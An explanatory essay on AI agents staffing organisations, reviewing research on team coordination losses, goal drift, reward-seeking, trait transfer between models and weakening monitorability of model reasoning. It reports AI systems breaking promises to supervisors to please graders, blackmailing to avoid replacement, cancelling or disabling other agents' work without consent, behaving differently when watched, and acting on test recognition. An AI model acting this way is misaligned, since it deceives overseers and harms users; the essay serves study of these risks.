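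Which effect matters more depends on the size of the losses. Suppose a firm's owners instruct a chief executive, whose orders then pass through six more layers. If each of the seven steps preserves 90 percent of what the owners intended, about 48 percent reaches the bottom. Now suppose AI staff raise the figure to 99 percent for each of the six lower steps. The first step, from people to AI, could then fall to about 51 percent before the owners would be better off with the human firm.

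The two relations can also affect each other. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, but may also find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. Cooperation between an AI supervisor and its AI workers helps the owners only if the AIs are working toward what the owners want.

An AI agent may also delegate to other AI agents without telling its user. Kolt explains that under the common law, an agent can usually appoint another agent only if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent and principal cannot communicate. Some AI agents can already create others to help with a task. If the new agent reports only to the one that created it, the user may know even less about its work than about the original agent's. If the original agent has misunderstood its instructions or is disloyal, obedient helpers will carry out its orders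 where human employees might have objected.

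## Whether copies of one model act as one agent

When an AI agent passes work to copies of itself, the copies have exactly the same weights as the original. Shulman, Dai and Patel expected such workers to have few conflicts with each other, while Hanson doubted that copies learning different jobs would keep the same values.

The disagreement is over two questions. The first is whether a team built from a single model loses less to agency and coordination costs than a human team does. The second is whether the team keeps its members' goals, so that it makes the choices any one copy would have made if it could see the whole job. In 2026 several groups of researchers compared teams of AI agents with single agents. Their results bear directly on the second question but only indirectly on the first, because the researchers did not give human teams the same work.

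### Teams with one goal

A team of agents usually does more computing than a single agent, and may give better answers only for that reason. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed this advantage by fixing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) available for reasoning, then either giving them all to one agent or dividing them among a team. They tested four models on questions that required several facts in succession, using five kinds of team, including a chain of workers that passed notes forward and a pair of debaters.

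With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, some teams did better than the single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.0 percent for the debaters and 37.6 percent for the chain. At every token limit above the lowest, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *C* be everything the single agent can see, *M* the messages that team members pass on, and *Y* the right answer. Since *M* comes from *C*, it cannot reveal more about the answer:

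*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with *C* could always write the messages itself and answer from those, so it need never do worse. But this assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it sees, and real models overlook things in long texts. When Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the text, well-organised teams overtook the single agent, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

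Many earlier reports of successful teams did not allow for the extra computing that teams use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times and combine the results. In one study, single agents were right 67.0 percent of the time. A majority vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7 percent of the time, but debate lowered the teams' accuracy to 71.5 percent.

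Discussion can lower accuracy even if an agent is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30 percent chance of correcting it, while an agent with the right answer has a 10 percent chance of abandoning it. If 90 percent of the agents start out right, a round of discussion corrects 3 percent of all agents and misleads 9 percent, so accuracy falls to 84 percent. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, discussion helps only while accuracy is below *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and *b* is the chance of abandoning a right one. In this example, that limit is 75 percent.

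The debaters all read the same question, so they had no facts to pool, but organisations often divide work because nobody can know everything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual copies showed that the other was better. A single copy with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the most capable model, Mythos 5, were right about 85 percent of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

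The copies had the same weights and goal, so their mistake was a coordination cost rather than an agency cost. Human groups make the same mistake because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Adding agents can make it harder for a group to pool information. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one patch of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and lower in larger groups of up to 128, which could split into camps supporting different countries. Groups of eight did best when they combined two different models, which counts against staffing a whole firm with copies of one model.

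Teams lose less efficiency when the work divides into independent pieces. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. If only flaws in the core code are counted, these agents found about as many per token as agents that worked separately.

### A consultancy less ethical than its members

A team might also do things that its members would refuse to do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

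Ten of the tasks were requests to a simulated consultancy. Each request was based on a case that a US federal agency had brought. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. It mentions that its most profitable customers often come from poor households and minority communities and frequently refinance their loans or pay late fees. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed each other, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the discussion.

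The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager who divided the work among coders, who approved each other's changes. One task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

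Seven AI models graded the consultancy's proposals. They judged business value by the standards of a consulting competition, and ethics by criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The researchers evaluated the software by running the finished programs and counting views, false stories, costs and missed cases of sepsis.

The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps. In one example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested financial education and clearer loan terms instead. The consultancy proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. In their summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 10 out of 100 for business and 100 for ethics on this task,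 while the consultancy scored 80 and 35.

The next table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, in points out of 100. Opus 4.5 is a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety when it works as an agent.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News recommendations | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
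| Sepsis treatment | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the news task, single agents and teams using it were more cautious by the same amount, so the gap remained. Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, mostly had no gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send or format their emails properly. All five models date from 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the size of the gap in current models.

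Refusals explain only about a fifth of the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1. Single agents refused more requests than teams did, and a refusal earned top marks for ethics, but excluding refusals only narrows the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' seven-point scale. Human raters who read 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though only one person rated each proposal.

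Whether the consultancy was disloyal depends on whose agent it was. The bank's agency costs fell because it got more of what it had asked for, but Anthropic, which had trained the model to avoid such harm, got less of what it wanted.

### Narrow roles and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved differently. A manager divided each job into parts, and anything the manager left out of the instructions for a part tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their work. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics.

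In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. As a result, 88 percent of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20 percent for the single agent. The contradiction was the same sort of mistake as the one that destroyed the Mars orbiter. Neither agent could see the other's work, and neither gained from the contradiction.

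Other failures occurred after an agent had noticed the problem. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical objections and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Some tried to be helpful by adding a caveat to a harmful proposal instead of rejecting it. In the software team, an agent approved a colleague's plan to favour misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself.

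This explanation comes from transcripts, and another part of the study supports it less. The researchers sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with different sizes, structures and proportions of specialists. These differences had little effect on ethics, but telling some agents to ignore ethics had a clear effect. If narrow roles were the main cause, teams with more specialists should have done worse on ethics. Still, all 90 versions divided the work, so the comparison does not rule out the explanation.

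Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* gives an example in which the agents had no obvious temptation to misbehave. Its author, Rohit Krishnan, simulated a service company with five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. An important customer had an outage long enough to entitle it to a credit and a review. The finance agent described the cause vaguely, the engineering agent left out part of that description, and the operations agent updated the official record from what remained. The company's system then showed that the clock on the outage had stopped before the customer was owed anything.

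In the fifth round, Krishnan gave all five agents the decisive evidence, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. A single agent in the same scenario got it right. Lost information explains how the error began, but it doesn't explain why the error persisted after all five agents had the evidence.

Krishnan had to try several designs before he got this result. Teams stayed accurate when the evidence appeared early, when the test looked like an invitation to lie, or when everyone could read the same shared memo. His simulation therefore shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common. It also suggests that a shared memo could be an easy safeguard.

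### How group size changes what copies choose

Copies with identical roles can also reach decisions that their individual preferences would not predict. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired copies each chose one of two words, and each gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five rounds, and nobody asked the whole group to agree, yet groups nearly always settled on one word.

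The researchers tested four models on 11 pairs of words, such as "straight" and "gay". To simulate large groups, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities. Direct tests with the models gave similar results.

Sometimes a group exaggerated the preference its members started with. In other cases, members with no preference formed a group that had one. Groups of GPT-4o copies choosing between "White" and "African" became more predictable as they grew:

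| Number of copies | Chance that the group settles on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A group could even reverse its members' preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because a copy's first choice does not show how it will respond to disagreement. If copies slightly favour one word at first but readily abandon it after a mismatch, and rarely abandon the other word, the other word will tend to spread. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can still decide the outcome, but in a large group they average out and the pattern of switching decides it.

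Flint and colleagues point out that disagreement between a group and its members is different from disagreement with human values, and a game with two words is far simpler than office work. But the result is a problem for Shulman's plan to test a saved mind and then start a million copies. Groups became fully predictable at sizes from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on one copy or a small group might miss what a large group would do. Anderson likewise argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safe individual agents do not guarantee a safe group.

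### Agents that serve different people

Copies of one model can have conflicting aims simply because different people give them instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted a share of something scarce. It compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

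In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the greatest possible value and the team 30 percent. Many agents in large teams never acted. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share that did anything fell from 82 percent in teams of 4 to 25 percent in teams of 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per trial. This interference harmed individual users, but it probably does not explain the teams' poor results, because the trials where it occurred usually had higher total scores.

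Some of the losses came from missing information. In one setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it often acted before the message reached its context. When the researchers blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 trials succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran the trials without this block.

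In a fully booked clinic, each urgent patient's agent had to find an appointment and rebook the patient it displaced. GPT-5.6-sol's teams succeeded 93 percent of the time when patients gave all the facts in one call, but only 57 percent of the time when the facts arrived over several calls. The coordinator succeeded 97 and 93 percent of the time, respectively. Opus 5's agents had a different problem. For 57 percent of the patients they failed when facts arrived over several calls, the agent in charge had every relevant fact but still did not make a suitable booking.

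The coordinator served everyone and also saw everything, so its advantage does not show how much of the loss came from clashing interests. In the shared-budget setting, the researchers added a lead agent to the Claude teams and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, even though their users still wanted different things. This suggests that much of the loss probably occurred because nobody was responsible for setting priorities.

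Anthropic tested conflicting goals more directly by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each copy soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote software that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, though in some of those trials one copy had first locked the others out. Most trials with two older models ended by force or were never settled.

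The copies shared the same weights but fought because they took their goals from their instructions. Dai's firm would avoid this conflict if every copy worked for the same chief executive and received consistent orders. A large firm would still have to keep its departments from issuing contradictory orders.

### Disloyal agents or a badly informed team

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that an AI supervisor has the same problem with its helpers as an employer has with employees. For this to be true, they say, the helpers must know things the supervisor does not and have goals that conflict with the supervisor's.

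The first condition is easy to meet. Each helper has its own context, and the supervisor's context may be too small to hold all of them. Nobody can reliably read a model's intentions from its weights, and the reasoning it writes down may be hidden or misleading. Better technology might help, but Rauba and colleagues argue that a supervisor would have little reason to delegate if it had to check everything.

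For the second condition, they cite experiments on scheming, in which AI models secretly pursued goals their operators had not chosen. In simulations, for example, some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Rauba and colleagues classify scheming in economists' terms. If an agent breaks the rules where nobody can see, the problem is moral hazard, or hidden action. If it hides what kind of agent it is by behaving well until people trust it with more power, the problem is adverse selection. The remedies would be audits, screening tests and rewards that make honesty the agent's best choice.

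Most of this evidence is about models deceiving people, and it may not apply to copies that work for each other. If all the copies had the same secret goal, they might cooperate well with each other while deceiving their owners.

Rauba and colleagues also say that private information is not a problem in itself if agents report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. Anthropic's hiring experiment is strong evidence against this. The copies had no reason to mislead each other, yet most groups chose the wrong option because they did not make good use of what individual members knew. The experiments differ in which of the two conditions they test:

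| Experiment | Did the agents have the same goal? | Did they have the same information? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela's equal-token teams | Yes | Partly | Lost information |
| Anthropic's groups with private facts | Yes | No | Lost information |
| Shen and colleagues' organisations | One overall task, but different roles | No | Mainly lost information |
| Flint and colleagues' naming game | Yes, to match their partners | No | How a group forms a preference |
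| Paliskara and colleagues' teams | No | No | Clashing interests and lost information together |
| Anthropic's rival programmers | No | No | Mainly clashing interests |

When copies share one goal, coordination failure explains the results better than disloyalty does. The principal-agent explanation fits better when agents serve different users, although even then each agent may be loyal to its own user, and the conflict is between the users.

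Roles make the distinction less clear. An agent told to act as a finance controller may treat a tidy finance report as its goal and neglect the rest of the company's work, much as Holmström and Milgrom's clerk neglects letters. The clerk does this to earn a bonus, but Krishnan's agents had none, so rewriting the role would probably help more than offering a reward.

Some failures fit neither reading. Krishnan's agents and many of the clinic's had the facts they needed and no evident reason to ignore them, but failed to act on them. Better messages or incentives would not have helped, though more capable models may fail this way less often.

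### Measuring the loss at each layer

A more decisive experiment would use one model and one goal, and vary only the number of layers between the agent that receives the goal and the agents that do the work. Each version would use the same total computation. Researchers could also give the top agent a rule to pass on, such as a ban on selecting customers by postcode, and check how often the agents at the bottom obeyed it.

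Suppose a team with one layer of delegation achieves 90 percent of what a single agent would. If each further layer loses another tenth, the losses compound as they do in Williamson's model of human hierarchies. If the loss comes only from initially dividing the work, the figure should stay close to 90 percent however many layers there are.

The researchers could then let every agent read the complete record. Any loss that disappeared would have come from missing information, and the rest from agents failing to use the information they had. Giving the agents different goals would show how much conflicting interests add to the loss.

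Human teams would have to do the same tasks as a baseline, because a loss that looks large compared with a single agent's may be small compared with a human office's. If copies lost less at each layer than people did, Dai and Patel would be right that copying makes large firms more efficient, even though the copies did not act as one agent.

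## Whether an AI's goals can be verified and held fixed while it learns

In Shulman's scenario, a government saves the mind of one trusted inspector and keeps replacing its working copies with fresh ones. This works only if the testers know the saved mind's goals, because every reset also restores any flaw they missed. The goals also have to stay the same while the copies learn what the job requires. A copy that learns nothing cannot drift, but it would be of little use in a job that keeps changing.

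An AI's goals could change as its context fills up during a long task, or through further training. Developers often train a new model partly on text that older models wrote, which may pass on more than the developers intend.

### Pressure during one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then came under pressure from news articles about rivals that were earning more and from investors who complained about returns, though nobody told them to change their goals. The researchers compared the percentage of its budget that each agent put into shares that suited its goal with and without this pressure. An agent whose percentage fell from 80 to 60 had a drift score of 0.2.

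All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The drift nearly disappeared when two added sentences told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

Drift returned in a harder version, in which agents pursued profit until the fund reached a certain size and then had to notice this and go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest cases it kept a few that it should have sold.

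To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, and the agent drifted much less. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

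Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, except in GPT-4o mini, which they had included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its original goal, with the full record of its trades in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away from that goal. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

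Some of this was poor execution rather than a change of goal. In the version where the goal switched partway through, several models named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old shares. The effect of an inherited record also depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest. The hospital's managers would see drift there as a failure, but many people would call it an improvement.

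A reset removes this kind of drift completely, since the weights never changed, but the operator also loses everything the copy had learned about the task. Giving the new copy its predecessor's notes could restore that knowledge, though the takeover experiment suggests that notes can pass on the drift too. That experiment used a long transcript from a weaker model, so a short summary that someone had checked might do less harm.

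### What further training can change

The agents' goals in these experiments came from a few sentences in their instructions. A model's training mainly determines whether it obeys such instructions and whether it is honest, and narrow training can change both a great deal.

In the best-known example, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. When asked eight questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including a suggestion to hire an assassin. The original model never gave such answers. Another copy learned from the same kind of code, but in its examples the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy continued to behave well, so the implied motive seems to have mattered more than the code.

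No tax agency would train its AI on sabotage, but developers routinely use reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program, scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behaviour is the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

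In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer wants. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

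| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late snapshot believed the grader wanted honesty, it was more honest than the early one. Testers who relied on an exam that the model expected to reward honesty would have judged the late snapshot more trustworthy.

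Højmark and colleagues also averaged results from 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned harmless matters of style. The models increasingly sided with the grader during training, although the trend varied between tests. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later snapshots simply believed documents more readily. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised the grader's influence on its behaviour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

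Because the o3 snapshots had no safety training, the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can do to a model's aims, but not how strong the effect is in products that people use. It also does not establish whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### How a rare habit spreads

Reinforcement learning resembles the selection among charities in the Price equation example, except that behaviours compete within one model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the winners. The developers measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began and how much better it scored than the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this kind, each batch of training adds the same amount to the logarithm of the behaviour's odds:

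log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] + *kgn*.

Here *p*₀ is the starting share of answers that show the behaviour, *p* is the share after *n* batches, *g* is the behaviour's scoring advantage, and *k* is a constant for the training method.

Suppose a bad habit appears in one answer in 1,000, and *kg* is 0.05. The habit will appear in 13 percent of answers after 100 batches and 96 percent after 200. Testers who read 100 answers from the model saved before this training would have had a 10 percent chance of seeing the habit.

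Across 318 training runs, the developers' predicted gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Their measurements at the start also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different scoring rules. Such predictions might help an AI keep its goals while it learns by letting developers reject a harmful scoring rule before they use it, although developers can only measure misbehaviours they have thought of.

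A theoretical model in *Physics of RL* suggests why trying to please the grader might spread especially well. Suppose developers divide the 200 batches equally among 20 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gains from ten batches, so with the same starting share and advantage as before, it would still appear in less than 0.2 percent of answers. Working out what the grader wants helps with every kind of task, so this habit gains from all 200 batches. The more varied the training, the rarer the habit can be at the start and still take over. If this holds outside the theoretical model, training one AI broadly enough to do every job in a firm would also make this kind of drift more likely.

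### What one model passes to another

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Harmful traits spread in the same way. A model that had learned from insecure code wrote number lists, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on these lists still gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of questions.

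The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both start from the same weights, training the second model to imitate the first model's output, on any subject, cannot move it away from the first if the training step is small enough.

This is a problem for Patel's plan to have a central AI absorb what its copies have learned. If the central AI trained on the copies' reports, it would meet the condition exactly, because every copy started with its weights. A reviewer could read every report and find nothing wrong, yet a habit that one copy had picked up might still spread. A new model built from scratch would probably avoid this, but it would not inherit the old model's good habits this way either. Its developers would have to train the goals in again and repeat the tests.

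### A file or a set of habits

Hanson doubted that anyone could install values in a mind the way one installs a small file, and *AGI and Lock-in* does not settle the question. Developers might be able to write down an AI's goals explicitly and keep them separate from everything it learns. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions and ways of thinking, and AI systems may do the same.

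Part of an AI agent's goal is in its written instructions, which a computer can preserve exactly and indefinitely. But whether the agent follows them depends on its training and on what else is in its context. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions halfway through a simulation, GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off usually kept pursuing the old one, in line with their own earlier trades.

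The traits that come from training look more like habits. Lessons about code changed a model's advice about marriage, which suggests that its values were not stored separately from the rest of what it had learned. But in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that much of the change in models that had gone wrong in this way depended on a single pattern of internal activity, which was most active on quotations from villainous characters. Suppressing the pattern reduced the harmful answers, and training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model.

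These findings are compatible if a model stores a broad trait compactly but many kinds of training can alter it. Engineers might then be able to repair drift much more easily than Hanson expected, provided they noticed it. They would still have to test the AI again after it learned, because they could not assume that new training would leave its goals unchanged. A slight shift towards pleasing the grader might be harder to notice than open malice, and might not have such a simple internal cause.

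### What testers can find out

Suppose testers offer Shulman's inspector 1,000 different bribes and it refuses all of them. They can be 95 percent confident that it would accept fewer than about three in 1,000 such offers. If a million copies then receive one offer each, as many as 3,000 might accept. This estimate also assumes that the copies treat real offers like staged ones. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised their experiment as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

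In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic tries to show that its models' goals are safe enough. It considers it very unlikely that the models have severe hidden flaws that affect their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the methods it used for the current models, and tests of the results. It thinks two of these lines of evidence, taken alone, make such flaws only "somewhat unlikely".

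Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has bad goals, and that each of three tests would miss them half the time but never fail a good model. If the tests are independent and the model passes all three, the chance that it has bad goals falls to 3 percent. But if the tests all miss bad goals in the same cases, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested, the chance falls only to 11 percent. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes as a limitation of its case.

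Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but removed nothing.

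That conclusion offers little support for saved templates. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, testers have not established what its goals are, and a more capable successor would lack that protection.

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes down, which may reveal aims that its actions do not, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's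 *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

Written reasoning that shows no sign of bad goals is weaker evidence of good ones than it was for earlier models, because recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This doesn't show that their goals are bad. Written reasoning is still useful, since recent models have trouble keeping a given subject out of it for tens of thousands of words, even when testers tell them to.

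Good scores on tests of a model's goals can also mislead. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A government that wanted to save a trustworthy AI inspector would therefore have no agreed standard for choosing one.

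### What resets cost and how to test them

The cost of resetting copies depends on how quickly they learn the job. Suppose a fresh copy produces 60 percent as much as a fully experienced one, and the gap closes by about a tenth each day. Suppose also that each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of drifting on any day, and stays that way until its next reset:

| Days between resets | Average output, compared with a fully experienced copy | Average share of copies that have drifted |
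|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 96% | 4.8% |

The best interval between resets depends on how much harm a drifted copy does. If it simply produces nothing, the best interval is about three months. If it does damage worth more than about 40 times an experienced copy's output, the operator should reset as often as possible. Daily resets might therefore suit an AI that controls weapons but waste much of the value of one that answers letters. In research, resets could lose far more value than in this example, because a fresh copy might never get far enough to make a discovery.

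Operators can reduce this loss by keeping some of what each copy learned, but then they risk keeping the drift. Notes can pass drift on through the context, as they did from GPT-4o mini to its successors, and training on a copy's work can pass on traits that no reviewer can see. Testing an experienced copy and saving it as the new template avoids both routes, but the result is only as reliable as the tests.

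The trading simulations lasted fewer than 80 steps, which is too short to show whether resets would keep an institution's goals fixed. A better experiment would run for months on a job whose rules and demands kept changing. One group of agents would keep everything it learned, a second would be reset at regular intervals but given its predecessors' notes, and a third would be reset at the same intervals without the notes. If the agents that were never reset did not drift, the experiment could not show that resets prevent drift.

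Researchers would also have to check the agents' goals in situations the agents did not recognise as tests. A reset would restore any flaw in the template that testers had missed, so one team could plant a flaw in some of the templates for a second team to find. The group with notes would matter most. If it worked nearly as well as the agents that were never reset and stayed as loyal as those without notes, an institution could have most of the benefits of both learning and resets. If its goals drifted, operators would have to decide how much learning to give up for each job.

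## Whether cheap AI labour undoes old designs

AI agents that operators reset often are well suited to translating old software, because the work divides into short tasks and engineers can compare each result with the original. By 2026 engineers were using agents to translate very large programs this way. Their experience helps test two explanations of why old designs last.

One explanation for why old designs persist is that skilled labour is expensive. Modernising the Defense Department's contract system, which dates from 1964, would take at least 23 years to pay for itself. If AI cut the cost of the work to a twentieth, the project could pay for itself in little more than a year. If this explanation is right, cheap AI labour should make old designs much easier to replace.

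The other explanation is that nobody knows everything that depends on an old design. If so, cheaper code would help much less, and AI might make things worse by adding code that no person has read. Commenters on a post about the future of software on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, took both sides. One thought AI could well cut labour costs tenfold within the decade. Another warned that much of the "ugly cruft" in old programs is really bug fixes that took a lot of time and customer feedback to produce.

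### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers would need about a year to translate them into Rust.

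In May 2026, Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work cost about $165,000 and used up to 64 agents at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another fixed the faults they found. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

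Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and on Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the translation only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent left a placeholder number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too low for some real projects.

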